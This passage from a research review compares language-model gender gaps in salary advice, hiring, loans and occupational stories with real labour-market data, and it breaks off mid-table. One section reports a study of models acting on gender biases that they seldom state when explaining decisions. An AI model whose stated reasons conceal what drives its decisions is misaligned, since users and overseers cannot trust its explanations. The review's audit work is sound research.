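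In the second experiment, the models ranked 25 terms by priority. Remote work and parental leave each had odds of 2.3 to 1 of ranking higher for women than for men. The models gave higher priority to company shares, relocation help and severance pay for men. Only wellness programmes showed no significant gender difference.

To test whether these differences followed traditional gender roles, the researchers asked 500 American adults to rate each term from −10 (associated with a family's breadwinner) to +10 (associated with its main caregiver). They compared these ratings with how much more importance the models gave each term for men than for women. The more people associated a term with caregiving, the less the models tended to prioritise it for men relative to women. The correlation was −0.71, where −1 would mean that the two measures ranked the terms in exactly opposite orders. The direction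 of the relationship is clear, but its strength is uncertain because there were only 25 terms (95% confidence interval −0.86 to −0.45).

Born and colleagues reject the defence that the models are only predicting what women want. They cite research in which the difference between women's and men's interest in family-friendly terms shrank once people saw how much long-term pay they would lose by choosing such terms. The prompts didn't mention children or family duties, so the models had no evidence that a particular woman would accept that loss.

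### Estimates from matched résumés

Keita and colleagues asked models to estimate salaries rather than give advice. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) read the matched résumés both as a recruiter who works under time pressure and has no training in avoiding bias, and as a senior human-resources expert who uses standard pay frameworks and has had fairness training.

The model gap of −0.97% to −2.74% amounts to $756 to $2,715 a year. Women's averages were lower in all ten combinations of model and role and in each of the six racial and ethnic groups, and the result held across 48 different analyses of the data. Describing the evaluator as trained in fairness made little difference. Instructing the models to consider the whole profile significantly changed only GPT-3.5's gap, which narrowed by $321.

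To separate the effect of the names from that of the gendered descriptions, the researchers took 300 of the résumés and made four versions of each, for White and for Black candidates:

- a woman's name with the "female" wording
- a woman's name with the "male" wording
- a man's name with the "female" wording
- a man's name with the "male" wording

The name effect, which includes the title and pronouns, is the difference between a woman's and a man's version with the same wording. The wording effect is the difference between the two wordings under the same name. Suppose a model gives the four versions $80,000, $81,500, $81,000 and $82,500, in the order of the list. The name effect is −$1,000 with either wording, and the wording effect is −$1,500 with either name. They add up to the −$2,500 gap between the first and last versions.

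The table gives the results as percentages of the average for the original male versions. An asterisk marks effects that were not statistically significant, and some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Role and model | Name effect | Wording effect | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter, GPT-4o-mini | +0.4%* | −1.0% | −0.6% |
| Recruiter, DeepSeek | −1.4% | −1.0% | −2.4% |
| Recruiter, Llama | −1.3% | −2.3% | −3.5% |
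| Recruiter, Mistral | −1.1% | −2.4% | −3.5% |
| Senior expert, GPT-4o-mini | +0.2%* | −1.5% | −1.3% |
| Senior expert, DeepSeek | −0.4%* | −1.5% | −1.9% |
| Senior expert, Llama | −1.9% | −1.6% | −3.5% |
| Senior expert, Mistral | −0.5%* | −2.8% | −3.2% |

The wording lowered women's estimates in all eight cases, while the name detectably lowered them in only four. The name effect is the stronger evidence of gender bias, because the "male" wording included phrases such as "senior manager" and "board committee chair", which might reasonably raise a model's salary estimate for anyone. This test found no detectable name effect for GPT-4o-mini, although that model suggested slightly lower research-assistant wages for girls in another test, based on names alone.

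The models understate the adjusted gap of −8.4%. A benchmark based on full work histories would change that only if it shrank the real gap to about 3% or less.

### Salaries of invented workers

Van der Linden and colleagues collected profiles of invented workers from language models and found almost no pay gap between women and men. The median gap within occupations was zero in the profiles from GPT-4, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, and $750 in those from Gemini 2.5. The real gap is $7,592, about 12% of what a typical American man working full time earned in 2023.

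Salaries in these profiles varied by occupation but hardly at all by gender. Male software developers, for example, earn about $14,000 a year more than women in the same job, but three of the four models gave both the same salary. The models ranked occupations by pay fairly accurately, but some of the salaries were far too high. GPT-4's median salary for chief executives was more than double the official figure, and Gemini's was about 15 times as high.

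The flattening is less certain than a median gap of zero suggests. Models often made nearly everyone in an occupation the same gender, so women's and men's pay could be compared in only 11 to 24 occupations, depending on the model. Medians can also hide small gaps. If a model gives most nurses of each sex $75,000 and the rest $80,000, both medians are $75,000, even if a larger share of the men get $80,000.

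### Earlier comparisons with official pay

Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024), in *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, ran into this problem with medians and compared averages instead. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 act as a hiring manager and recommend salaries for candidates with 320 different first names. One version of the prompt gave only a name and an occupation, and the other added a biography with all signs of gender removed.

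When the prompt gave only a name and an occupation, GPT-3.5's salary offers differed detectably by gender in 4 of 28 occupations, and Llama 3's in 12. When the prompt included a biography, women got lower offers in almost every occupation with a detectable difference. The exceptions were DJ, model and rapper.

The researchers compared the gaps for 16 occupations with earnings from a US Census Bureau survey. The table shows the average size of the gap, regardless of which sex was ahead.

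| | Name and occupation only | With a biography |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.14% | 0.40% |
| Llama 3 | 0.42% | 1.01% |
| Official earnings | 13.03% | No matching figure |

Adding a biography widened the gap in both models, but in the school-counselling study, concrete facts about a student mostly reduced the effect of labels. More information about a person therefore doesn't reliably reduce gender bias.

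An average that ignores direction also hides cases where the model reverses the real gap. Women earn 3.0% more than men as paralegals and 7.9% more as interior designers. Yet Llama 3 offered White women 0.5% less than White men with the same biography for a paralegal job, and 1.8% less for an interior design job. The official figures compare all women and men in an occupation, so men may still earn more than women with the same career history. But these results give no sign that the model had learned which occupations pay women more than men.

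In *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models*, Salinas, Shah and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and Meta's LLaMA to suggest jobs, with average pay, for a friend who had just lost his or her job. Most prompts added that the friend might have to return to a particular country. The models suggested trades such as plumbing more often for men, and assistant and administrative jobs more often for women. A gap in the suggested pay could therefore come from the choice of jobs as well as from unequal pay for the same job.

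For job titles that matched official statistics, ChatGPT gave women and men almost equal pay, while LLaMA's gaps were smaller than the real ones. Averaging the median salaries for the 19 countries and for the prompts that named no country gives an estimated overall gap of +1.5% for ChatGPT and −6.3% for LLaMA. The appropriate comparison is the raw gap of −16.4%, since the prompt gave no occupation. LLaMA's result is not very reliable, because its gap ranged from −25% for Spain to +12% for Russia.

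### The results beside real pay gaps

The table compares each result with the observed gap that best fits the information in the prompt. The percentages for Born and colleagues assume salary targets of $150,000 to $200,000 for men.

| Request | Model gap | Observed gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, gender stated (Born and colleagues) | About −1% to −2% | −8.4% | Understates |
| Advice, names, four-model average (Born and colleagues) | About −3% to −4% | −8.4% | Understates |
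| Advice, Llama 3.3 (Born and colleagues) | About −1% | −8.4% | Understates, nearly flat |
| Advice, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Born and colleagues) | About −8% to −11% | −8.4% | Mirrors or slightly exaggerates |
| Advice, job in Denver (Sorokovikova and colleagues) | Negative for some jobs, no overall figure | −8.4% | Same direction for those jobs, size varies |
| Estimate from a résumé (Keita and colleagues) | −1.0% to −2.7% | Smaller than −8.4% | Understates |
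| Invented workers, three models (van der Linden and colleagues) | 0% | About −12% | Flattens |
| Invented workers, Gemini 2.5 (van der Linden and colleagues) | About −1% | About −12% | Understates, nearly flat |
| Offer from name and occupation (Nghiem and colleagues) | 0.1% to 0.4%, either direction | 13%, either direction | Flattens |
| Offer from a biography (Nghiem and colleagues) | 0.4% to 1.0%, mostly negative | Smaller than −8.4% | Understates, nearly flat |
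| Job suggestions, ChatGPT (Salinas and colleagues) | +1.5% | −16.4% | Flattens |
| Job suggestions, LLaMA (Salinas and colleagues) | −6.3% | −16.4% | Understates |

Most of the models understate or flatten the real gap, and none clearly reverses it overall. The exception is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is newer than most of the others, so newer models don't necessarily have smaller gaps. The −8.4% figure covers workers in all kinds of jobs in 2010, and the gap among today's managers and consultants may differ.

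### Why a small gap is still unequal treatment

A model that understates the real pay gap is not necessarily fairer than the labour market. The test that separated names from wording compared versions with the same career and description, so DeepSeek's name effect of −1.4% was entirely a response to the name, title and pronouns. By contrast, an unknown part of the real gap of −8.4% may come from differences that surveys don't record, such as willingness to travel.

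Small differences in starting pay also add up. In the role of a recruiter reading the full set of résumés, DeepSeek estimated salaries $1,924 lower for women than for men. If an employer paid those salaries and gave everyone a 3% rise each year, a woman would earn about $22,000 less than a man over ten years. If many employers used the same model, she could face the same shortfall at each one.

Gaps of this size are easy to miss. Keita and colleagues mention an EU rule that requires a joint pay assessment when women's and men's pay in the same category of workers differs by at least 5% without an objective reason. A company could follow any of their five models and stay below that threshold. Individual users are even less likely to notice the gap because, as Born and colleagues point out, a job candidate never sees the advice that an identical candidate of the other sex would have received.

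### Why the market gap does not justify lower advice

Women's lower average earnings do not justify setting them lower salary targets, because a target is an opening position in a negotiation and should depend on how much this employer would pay this candidate. If the employer has set aside $180,000 for the post, a woman who asks for $165,000 may lose $15,000.

Advising women to ask for less pay could also help create the pay gap that seems to justify the advice. If women follow it and settle for less, later pay statistics will show a gap, and a model trained on them may again suggest less. None of these studies measured whether users follow the advice, so the size of this effect is unknown.

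### Could lower advice protect women from a backlash?

A better defence is that a careful adviser might suggest a lower target to a woman to protect her, since employers may react badly to women who ask for more. In experiments published in 2007, Hannah Riley Bowles (who also worked on the study of 86,000 queries), Linda Babcock and Lei Lai found that people were less willing to work with candidates who had tried to negotiate their pay, and that the penalty was generally larger for women.

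Whether that is good advice depends on the size of the risk. Asking for more is worthwhile, on average, if:

chance of getting the extra pay × extra pay > added risk of losing the offer × cost of losing it

Suppose a woman has an even chance of getting the extra $5,820 that the four models advised men to request, and that losing the offer would cost her $40,000. Counting only the first year's pay, asking is worthwhile unless it raises the risk of losing the offer by more than about 7 percentage points. For Claude's gap of $15,915, the threshold is about 20 points. Social penalties short of a lost offer would lower these thresholds, and higher pay in later years would raise them.

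Evidence from a real job market suggests that the risk to women of asking for higher pay can be small. In *The Role of the Ask Gap in Gender Pay Inequality* (2024), the economist Nina Roussille studied a recruitment website for technology workers, where candidates state the salary they want. Women asked for about 3% less than men with similar résumés, and this explained nearly all of the gap in the salaries employers offered. When the site began to show some candidates the typical salary for similar people, the gaps in requests and offers disappeared. Employers showed little sign of penalising women for asking for as much as men. However, these candidates typed a figure into a profile, which may provoke less hostility than bargaining face to face.

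The models' answers only partly support the backlash explanation. If fear of a backlash were the whole cause, the gap should disappear when nobody is negotiating. Yet Keita's recruiters and Nghiem's hiring managers also gave women lower figures, even though the candidates had requested nothing. Backlash could still explain why Claude's gap in advice was so much larger, but the studies did not test Claude on both tasks. The priorities the models gave to other terms are also inconclusive, because models would favour parental leave for women and company shares for men whether they had learned only traditional gender roles or had also learned that employers punish women for breaking them.

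A direct test would add one sentence to the advice prompt, saying that the employer will not learn the candidate's gender until the salary is final. The employer then couldn't penalise women for being assertive, so any remaining gap would need another explanation.

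## When the direction changes with the task, the model or the wording

Models that offer women less pay often favour women in hiring. In several audits they also approved women's loans or university applications slightly more often than identical ones from men. Most results that favour women do not reverse a real gender gap, because employers in recent field experiments showed little preference for men and most of the pay results that favour women are close to zero. The clearest reversal in pay comes from one small model, Llama-3, which tended to choose women for better-paid jobs.

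### Hired more often, offered less

Gerszberg and colleagues asked each model three separate questions about the same résumé: how qualified the candidate was on a scale from 1 to 10, whether to hire them, and how much to pay them. They used 120 résumés, five from each of 24 fields. One set of prompts signalled gender with typical women's and men's names, and the other with names such as Jordan and Casey followed by pronouns such as "(she/her)". The models date from 2023 and 2024 and include GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 2.

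Most of the models hired women more often, offered them less money and rated them as slightly more qualified. GPT-4 and Gemini did not offer women less on average, though they did not reverse the pay gap either. With the plain prompt, neither model's offers differed detectably between women and men.

The paper's figures are easy to confuse because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures |
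|---|---|
| 14.46% | How much more likely women were than men to be hired, all models combined |
| Almost 16% | Men's lead over non-binary candidates in the share of offers above the average, in one version of Llama 2 |
| 89 cents per dollar | Women's pay relative to men's in the most unequal case: one model, one field, one prompt |
| Under 3 cents per dollar | The pay gap between women and men with all fields combined |

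The 16% figure is not a pay gap, and it doesn't concern women. Two groups can also differ greatly in their share of above-average offers but very little in average pay. Suppose a model offers everyone either $79,000 or $81,000, and gives the higher figure to 60% of men and 40% of women. Men are then 20 percentage points more likely to get an above-average offer, but women's average offer is only 0.5% lower.

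The 89-cent figure is the largest gap among more than 1,200 combinations of model, gender cue, prompt and field, each based on five résumés. The most extreme of so many results would look large even if the true gap were the same everywhere. The gap of under 3 cents is a better summary, and it understates the real adjusted gap of −8.4% or somewhat less.

Hiring preferences depended heavily on the prompt's wording. When names signalled gender, the plain prompt led to significantly different hiring rates for women and men in only two of six models. Adding an instruction to uphold "diversity, equity, and inclusion" by being fair and unbiased raised that number to five. With one of the added instructions, a version of Llama 2 was up to three times as likely to hire women as men. Pay offers depended more on whether names or pronouns signalled gender. With the plain prompt, offers to women and men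 differed significantly in two of six models when names were used, and in five of seven when pronouns were used.

### Choosing between two résumés

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two résumés from the same profession, one with a woman's name and one with a man's. Rozado then repeated each comparison with the names swapped. Across 70 professions and almost 31,000 choices, the models picked the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 favoured women.

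A model that ignored gender would pick the same résumé both times, choosing the woman once and the man once. The 56.9% figure means that the woman won both times in about 14 more pairs per 100 than the man did.

The preference almost vanished when the models rated résumés one at a time. Women's average rating was only 0.09 standard deviations higher, and no single model showed a significant difference. A model can give two similar résumés the same score, but if it has to choose one, even a slight leaning can determine its choice. An employer might therefore see almost no gender gap when using a model to score applicants separately, but a clear one when using the same model to choose between finalists.

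Stating each candidate's gender on the résumé raised the share of women chosen to 58.9%. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and alternated which label stood for the woman, the preference for women disappeared, so the gender cues had caused it.

Stereotypes influenced the size of the preference but not its direction. The models favoured women in all 70 professions, although the lead among carpenters could be due to chance. The preference was stronger in professions where more women work, with a correlation of 0.48. Models also wrote the résumés, which were similar in quality. Real applicants differ more, so fewer choices would be close enough for gender to change the result.

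### Hiring, loans and university admissions

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models for biases they don't mention when they explain decisions on job applications, loan applications and university admissions. A separate model read sample applications and suggested features that might influence the outcome, such as gender, religion or formal writing. Models then wrote two versions of each application that were meant to differ only in one of these features.

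The researchers counted a feature as a hidden bias if it significantly changed the decisions and the model seldom gave it as a reason. All 22 of the hidden gender biases they found favoured women:

- by 2.8 to 5.1 percentage points in hiring
- by 1.5 to 2.8 points in loan approvals
- by 2.6 to 6.0 points in university admissions

The 22 results in the same direction are weaker evidence than they seem. They come from only 13 combinations of model and task, because the researchers varied gender in several ways, such as changing a pronoun or first name or adding the word "male". The researchers also excluded biases that appeared in the models' stated reasons, and some of those could have favoured men. The hiring test covered only software engineering, so it can't show whether the models would also favour women for jobs in nursing or construction.

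The direction of the bias stayed the same when the researchers repeated parts of the study, but its size changed. In five runs of the loan test on one model, they found a gender bias every time and never found contradictory biases. They also had the altered résumés for the hiring test rewritten twice, making three sets. One version of the gender bias measured 2.0 points in the first two sets and 0.2 in the third.

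### What real employers do

A model's hiring preference has to be compared with hiring data, because pay gaps don't show whom employers choose. The best evidence comes from field experiments that count callbacks for matched applications. *On the trajectory of discrimination*, a 2023 meta-analysis by Michael Schaerer and colleagues, combined 85 such experiments, covering 361,645 applications from 1976 to 2020.

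In the earlier decades, employers favoured men for jobs held mostly by men and jobs with a mix of both sexes. From 2009 onwards, that preference had disappeared and, if anything, slightly reversed. Employers preferred women for jobs held mostly by women throughout the period. This pattern fits a 2022 American experiment in which Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. They found no significant average difference between women and men, though some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

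Models that favour women therefore lean the same way as employers in jobs held mostly by women. In other jobs they still clearly favour women, while employers on average show little or no preference. Neither pattern reverses the recent hiring gap, but the same behaviour would often have been the reverse of what field experiments found in the 1980s.

The size of the preference is harder to compare, because employers in field experiments can call back both candidates or neither, while a forced choice can make a small preference look large. Suppose 100 vacancies each receive one application from a woman and one from a man. If employers call both candidates for 15 vacancies, only the woman for five and only the man for four, the callback rates are 20% for women and 19% for men. But the woman is chosen in five of the nine cases where the employer calls only one candidate, or 56%, which is close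 to the share in Rozado's study.

The results of Gerszberg and colleagues are easier to compare with employer callbacks, since their models judged one candidate at a time and could accept or reject each one. Women's 14.46% advantage in those results is larger than the recent average among employers, so the models probably exaggerated the real advantage. Loan approvals and university admissions would need their own benchmarks.

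### How choosing candidates creates a pay gap

A model can put women in worse-paid work without ever naming a salary. Suppose that it fills 100 jobs, half paying 300,000 rupees a year and half paying 200,000. It chooses women for 20 of the better-paid jobs and 30 of the others, and men for the rest. Women and men get 50 jobs each, and every job pays the same whoever gets it. The gap in average pay is:

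(share of women in better-paid jobs − share of men in better-paid jobs) × difference in pay = (40% − 60%) × 100,000 = −20,000 rupees

Men average 260,000 rupees, so the gap is −7.7%.

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) measured this effect in *Who Gets the Callback?* using 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government website. For each job, they told six small, freely downloadable models that "Mr. X" and "Ms. X" were equally qualified and asked which one to interview. About a third of the advertisements stated a salary range, so the researchers could compare the pay of jobs where the models chose the woman with the pay of jobs where they chose the man.

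The models disagreed about whom to choose, and some of their answers depended on which title came first in the prompt.

| Model | Women chosen | Women chosen, titles reversed | Pay gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 87.3% | 99.2% | −20% |
| Llama-3 | 73.2% | 99.5% | +15% |
| Granite-3.1 | 61.3% | 79.6% | −15% |
| Llama-3.1 | 41.0% | 41.1% | −4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 17.3% | 19.6% | About 0% |
| Ministral | 1.4% | 99.9% | +22% |

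These pay gaps are hard to compare because one model picks women for 1% of jobs and another for 87%, so the gaps are based on very different groups of jobs. Ministral's apparent advantage for women, for example, comes from a tiny group of jobs, mostly ones whose advertisements specified a woman.

To make the comparison fair, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi used the probability that each model assigned to choosing the woman. They set a cutoff for each model so that women got half of the jobs, namely those where this probability was highest. The pay gaps then became:

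| Model | Pay gap when women get half the jobs |
|---|---|
| Llama-3 | +16% |
| Llama-3.1 | −9% |
| Granite-3.1 | −9% |
| Qwen2.5 | −13% |
| Gemma-2 | −48% |
| Ministral | −57% |

Five of the six models now put women in worse-paid jobs, which is the basis for saying that most of the models favour men for better-paid work. Three of the six picked women more often than men, so the claim doesn't mean that most models picked men more often.

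Llama-3.1's choices followed gender stereotypes. It chose women for 31% of construction jobs and 50% of personal care jobs. In about 2% of the advertisements, employers explicitly asked for a man or a woman. Across broad occupational groups, these requests had a correlation of 0.84 with the model's choices, so the model mirrors the direction of Indian employers' stated preferences. The pattern remained when the researchers excluded these advertisements, so the explicit requests alone don't explain it.

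In Llama-3.1's original choices, the pay gap came from the kinds of jobs women got. It disappeared when the researchers compared jobs in the same occupation and state with similar requirements and conditions. With equal numbers of women and men, the model's gap was −9%, close to the American adjusted gap of −8.4%. The match is a coincidence, because the adjusted gap leaves out differences between occupations. A proper benchmark would measure how much of the Indian pay gap comes from women and men holding different jobs.

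Llama-3's gap of +16% is a better candidate for a real reversal, since women in India earn less than men on average. But the gap shrank when the researchers raised the cutoff for choosing a woman, and it disappeared when women got about 24% of the jobs. Llama-3.1, a later version from the same developer, tends in the opposite direction. So the reversal doesn't hold across the Llama family, let alone language models in general.

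### One salary question, several gender cues

Changing how a prompt signals gender can also change which gender a model favors. The table shows model gaps calculated from the salary advice that Tonneau and colleagues collected from three models.

| Model | Lowest gap | Highest gap | Cues that disagreed with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −0.1% | +0.7% | 2 of 7 |
| Llama-3.1 | −2.4% | +0.7% | 2 of 7 |
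| OLMo-2 | −2.4% | +0.4% | 2 of 7 |

In every model, at least one cue led to higher salaries for women and another to higher salaries for men, and the difference between the two cues was too large to be due to chance.

Names were the most consistent cue. In the salary, health and legal questions, no list of names led to a different conclusion about gender than the majority of cues did. This is reassuring for audits that swap names, but names aren't necessarily the correct cue, since a chatbot may infer a user's gender from earlier conversations instead.

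However, adding a conversation made the prompts roughly four to seven times as long, and the conversations came from different people who often asked about different things. The topic or style of the conversation, rather than gender, could therefore explain a change in the recommended salary. The gender cues also covered only Black and White users, so some of the differences may depend on combinations of gender and race.

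None of these results meaningfully reverses the real pay gap. The highest figure for women, +0.7%, is close to zero, while the real adjusted gap is −8.4%. The lowest, −2.4%, understates the real gap. Many of the other salary audits found a more consistent advantage for men, but most tested only one or two kinds of cue.

### What a finding has to survive

An audit that uses only one cue can get the direction of bias wrong. Across the three types of question that Tonneau and colleagues tested, a single cue led to a different conclusion about gender from the majority in 22.6% of cases. They recommend using several cues and reporting each result separately, because an average can hide opposite effects.

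Tests need to vary the wording of the prompt too. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi prompted Llama-3.1 to answer with different personalities. It chose women for 11% of jobs when told to be disagreeable, and for 95% when told to be open to new experiences. The disagreeable version refused to choose in 64% of cases, compared with 6% for the ordinary model, so its 11% comes from a much smaller set of answers. Few recruiters would give a model such instructions, but many describe a role for it to play.

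A small audit run only once could show a gender gap in either direction by chance. When Tonneau and colleagues sent GPT-5.2 the same 150 salary prompts five times, the average recommended salary for a given cue varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to $676. That is about 0.8% of a typical recommendation, more than the largest gender gap they found in that model. Their main test used up to a million prompts for each cue, which averages out most of this variation.

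If the model compares candidates, the auditor also has to swap their order. The models in Rozado's study chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time and the woman 56.9% of the time. Together, these figures imply that women won about 70% of the choices when they came first and 43% when they came second. An auditor who always listed the man first would have concluded that the same models favour men. The effect was even more extreme in Ministral, where reversing the titles raised the share of women chosen from almost none to almost all. Ministral preferred whichever title came in a particular position, so its choices are very weak evidence of gender bias.

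The preference for women in hiring has persisted across more of these tests than Llama-3's preference for giving women better-paid jobs. It appeared with names, pronouns and explicit statements of gender, under several wordings, and in all 22 of Rozado's models after the order was balanced. But Qwen2.5 chose women for fewer than one in five Indian jobs whichever title came first, so its preference for men is not an effect of order. That test gave the model only a title and a job advertisement, with no résumés to compare, which may explain part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because Gemma-2 was tested in both studies and favoured women in both.

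## What the comparison shows about the source of the bias

Comparing a model's gender gap with the real one shows how accurate the model is, but seldom why the model has a gap. A model might suggest lower pay for women because it learned about real wages, because it learned stereotypes, or because the women's names in the test sounded younger. The best evidence on causes comes from studies of which jobs models give to women and men in invented stories. Models largely keep the order of occupations from "men's jobs" to "women's jobs", and in the two models that researchers have followed through training, post-training increased the number of women in most occupations. No published study appears to have traced predicted grades or pay through training.

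### Four possible sources

The training text contains many true statements about gender gaps, such as news reports on the pay gap, tables of exam results and people's accounts of what they earn. A model could learn from these to predict lower pay for women without learning any stereotype about women's abilities.

The same text is full of stereotypes. Some exaggerate a real pattern, as when every nurse in a novel is a woman. Others contradict the facts. Many people believe boys are better at maths, for example, but girls get slightly better maths grades.

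Post-training could also create a gap if developers pushed the models too far in women's favour while trying to prevent prejudiced answers. This overcorrection hypothesis would explain why many models prefer women in hiring.

Finally, the test may produce a gap, because a first name also hints at age and social class, and a rare name gives the model little information.

### Why the direction of a gap settles little

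Most results fit more than one of these sources.

| Result | Facts | Stereotypes | Post-training that favours women | Side effects of names or prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher maths marks for girls | Fits real grades | Fits "girls work harder", not "boys are better at maths" | Fits | Fits if girls' names suggest richer families |
| Lower pay for women | Fits | Fits | Doesn't fit on its own | Fits if women's names sound younger |
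| Equal pay for invented workers | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Fits if it cancels an inherited gap | Fits if the prompt leads to one standard salary per job |
| Higher CEO ratings for White girls | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Fits | Fits if the girls' names sound older |

The bias can also come from a combination of sources. Suppose a model has learned from test scores that boys are 3% ahead in maths, and from wage data that young men earn 7% more than young women. Post-training then shifts every answer by 5 percentage points in favour of girls and women. The model will predict marks about 2% higher for girls than for boys, and wages about 2% lower for young women than for young men. GPT-4o-mini's answers were close to this. Both gaps are in the same direction as the real gaps in grades and pay, even though the model in the example has not learned that girls get better grades.

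A reversal is also hard to interpret. Overcorrection could explain why White girls get higher CEO ratings, and so could their older-sounding names. Names can't fully explain the bias in pay advice, because Born and colleagues found that models suggested lower salary targets for women even when the prompt stated the person's gender.

### Which jobs models give to women

Facts and stereotypes about jobs are easiest to tell apart where they differ. Researchers have measured both for hundreds of occupations, using labour statistics to count how many women do each job and surveys to find out how strongly people associate it with men or women.

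In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) had ten models write the opening of a story about a character in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation. The prompt asked for the character's full name but did not mention gender, so the name showed the gender the model had chosen. Women were at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men in only five. On average, the models' share of men was 14 to 29 percentage points below the share in American labour statistics.

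The researchers then ranked the occupations from most female to most male. All ten models' rankings were closer to people's perceptions than to the labour statistics. The researchers measured closeness with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of occupations that two rankings put in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. For GPT-4o mini, tau was 0.59 against the statistics and 0.67 against the perceptions. If there are no ties, its ranking matched the statistics on about 80% of pairs and the perceptions on about 84%.

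That difference is small, and the data may favour the perceptions. For example, the survey rated "writer" and "author" separately, but the labour statistics combine them. The survey is also from 2003, so a model that had learned old facts about who does which job could look as if it had learned stereotypes.

Bas (2024), in *Assessing Gender Bias in LLMs*, came to the opposite conclusion using the same kind of perception data. Five OpenAI models read sentences such as "Accountant maintains financial records and prepares budgets" and had to answer "male" or "female". Bas compared the probability of each answer with the two benchmarks, using a measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

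divergence = sum over both genders of: model's probability × log(model's probability ÷ benchmark's probability)

A score of zero is a perfect match. All five models were closer to the labour statistics than to people's perceptions.

The two studies conflict less than they seem, because Bas compared percentages and Chen's team compared rankings. In average percentages, the story-writing models were also closer to the labour statistics than to people's ratings, by about 5 points. This is because people rated the jobs as more male than they are, while the models made them more female. Bas's two benchmarks covered different sets of occupations, 404 for perceptions and 316 for statistics, which could account for part of the difference.

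Neither study can cleanly separate the influence of facts from that of stereotypes, because the stereotypes mostly match the facts. The studies show more clearly that a model can overstate the share of women in almost every job and still rank jobs in the usual order from most male to most female. To measure these two effects separately, Van der Linden and colleagues fitted a line relating the share of women among the workers a model invented to the real share in each occupation. The line's height at a typical occupation shows whether the model overstates or understates the share of women across occupations, and its slope shows whether the model exaggerates the differences between occupations. All four models they tested exaggerated these differences.

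The same test could be useful for pay. Post-training that simply favoured women would raise their predicted pay in every occupation and leave the ranking of the gaps unchanged. If a model had learned the real gaps, its ranking would reflect them, with women ahead in the few jobs where they earn more. Llama 3 failed this test for paralegals and interior designers, although its gaps were small.

### Women portrayed as younger than men

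Age allows a sharper comparison because its true value is not in dispute. According to census data, women and men in the American workforce do not differ systematically in age. But *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found that women appeared younger than men in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. Nine language models had the same association between gender and age. Across 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" and "chief of staff", those that GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, linked more strongly with men also tended to be linked more strongly with old age (a correlation of 0.87).

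The researchers also had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using women's and men's names that were similar in popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. The women in these résumés were still on average 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience. Since the names were matched for perceived age, the age difference apparently came from gender itself. An audit that matches names this way may therefore still find a gender gap that arises because the model treats women as younger.

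This could help explain the lower pay, because GPT-4o mini is also the model that suggested lower wages for girls. If each year of experience added 2% to pay, 0.9 fewer years would lower a woman's pay by about 1.8%, which is within the model's range of wage gaps (0.6% to 2.5%). However, students applying for an internship have little work experience, so they can't differ much in it, and nobody has tested the connection.

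The age gap is evidence that models learn distortions as well as facts, but the distortions don't have to come from false statements. The women in celebrity photographs on IMDb, a film website, really were 6.5 years younger on average than the men. A model that learned only true facts about film stars could still be wrong about the ages of accountants. The experience gap is harder to judge, because American women have had somewhat less work experience than men on average.

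### Direct questions and invented characters

A model may give accurate answers about women and men in general but not reflect them when it describes one person. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*. They asked 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks, and put the same question to eight models. They also had the models write material such as film scripts and podcasts about a person in each role, using prompts that did not mention gender.

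When asked directly, the models gave answers close to those of local people, with an average correlation of 0.81 for the five general-purpose models. In the scripts and other media, the same five models made far more of the characters men:

| | Direct question | Generated media |
|---|---|---|
| Men's share, average of 22 roles | 44% | 66% |
| Men's share, cooks | 16% | 79% |

The figures for direct questions are approximate because the researchers converted answers such as "most often done by men" into percentages. For comparison, about 75% of characters in film and television are men, so the models may have learned how fiction portrays people separately from what they learned about who does which job.

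The shift towards men was large with prompts in Hindi, Yoruba and Swahili. With English prompts about India, Kenya or Nigeria, it was small and could be due to chance. An audit in English can therefore miss a bias that users of other languages encounter.

These results seem to contradict the story-writing study, in which most characters were women. Kazemi and colleagues attribute the difference to the roles chosen, the nationality and language of the prompts, and how each study identified a character's gender. The direction of the skew thus depends on the task, as it does for pay and hiring.

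The survey is less useful for separating facts from perceptions. Across 12 occupations, Americans' answers had a correlation of 0.95 with official statistics, so a model that matched one would also match the other. In India the correlation was only 0.42, but official surveys there are a poor record of the facts because they miss much of women's informal work.

### What each training stage changed

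To find out whether post-training causes a bias, researchers need to compare the same model before and after that stage. They can't do this with most commercial models, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo models at several stages of training, along with the training data.

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) compared four training stages of a small OLMo 3 model with 7 billion parameters. Each prompt asked for a short life story about a person, giving their occupation and whether they had been to university but leaving the model to choose their gender. Another model classified the main character's gender in each of the 9,600 stories. It was right 90.5% of the time on stories where the researchers had specified the gender.

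The table shows how the odds of a female character changed. Odds are the number of women divided by the number of men, so an odds ratio of 2 means the odds doubled. The last column converts the ratios into shares of women for a job in which the base model makes half the characters women.

| Stage | What the model learns from | Odds ratio against the base model | 95% confidence interval | Share of women |
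|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Ordinary text | 1 | | 50% |
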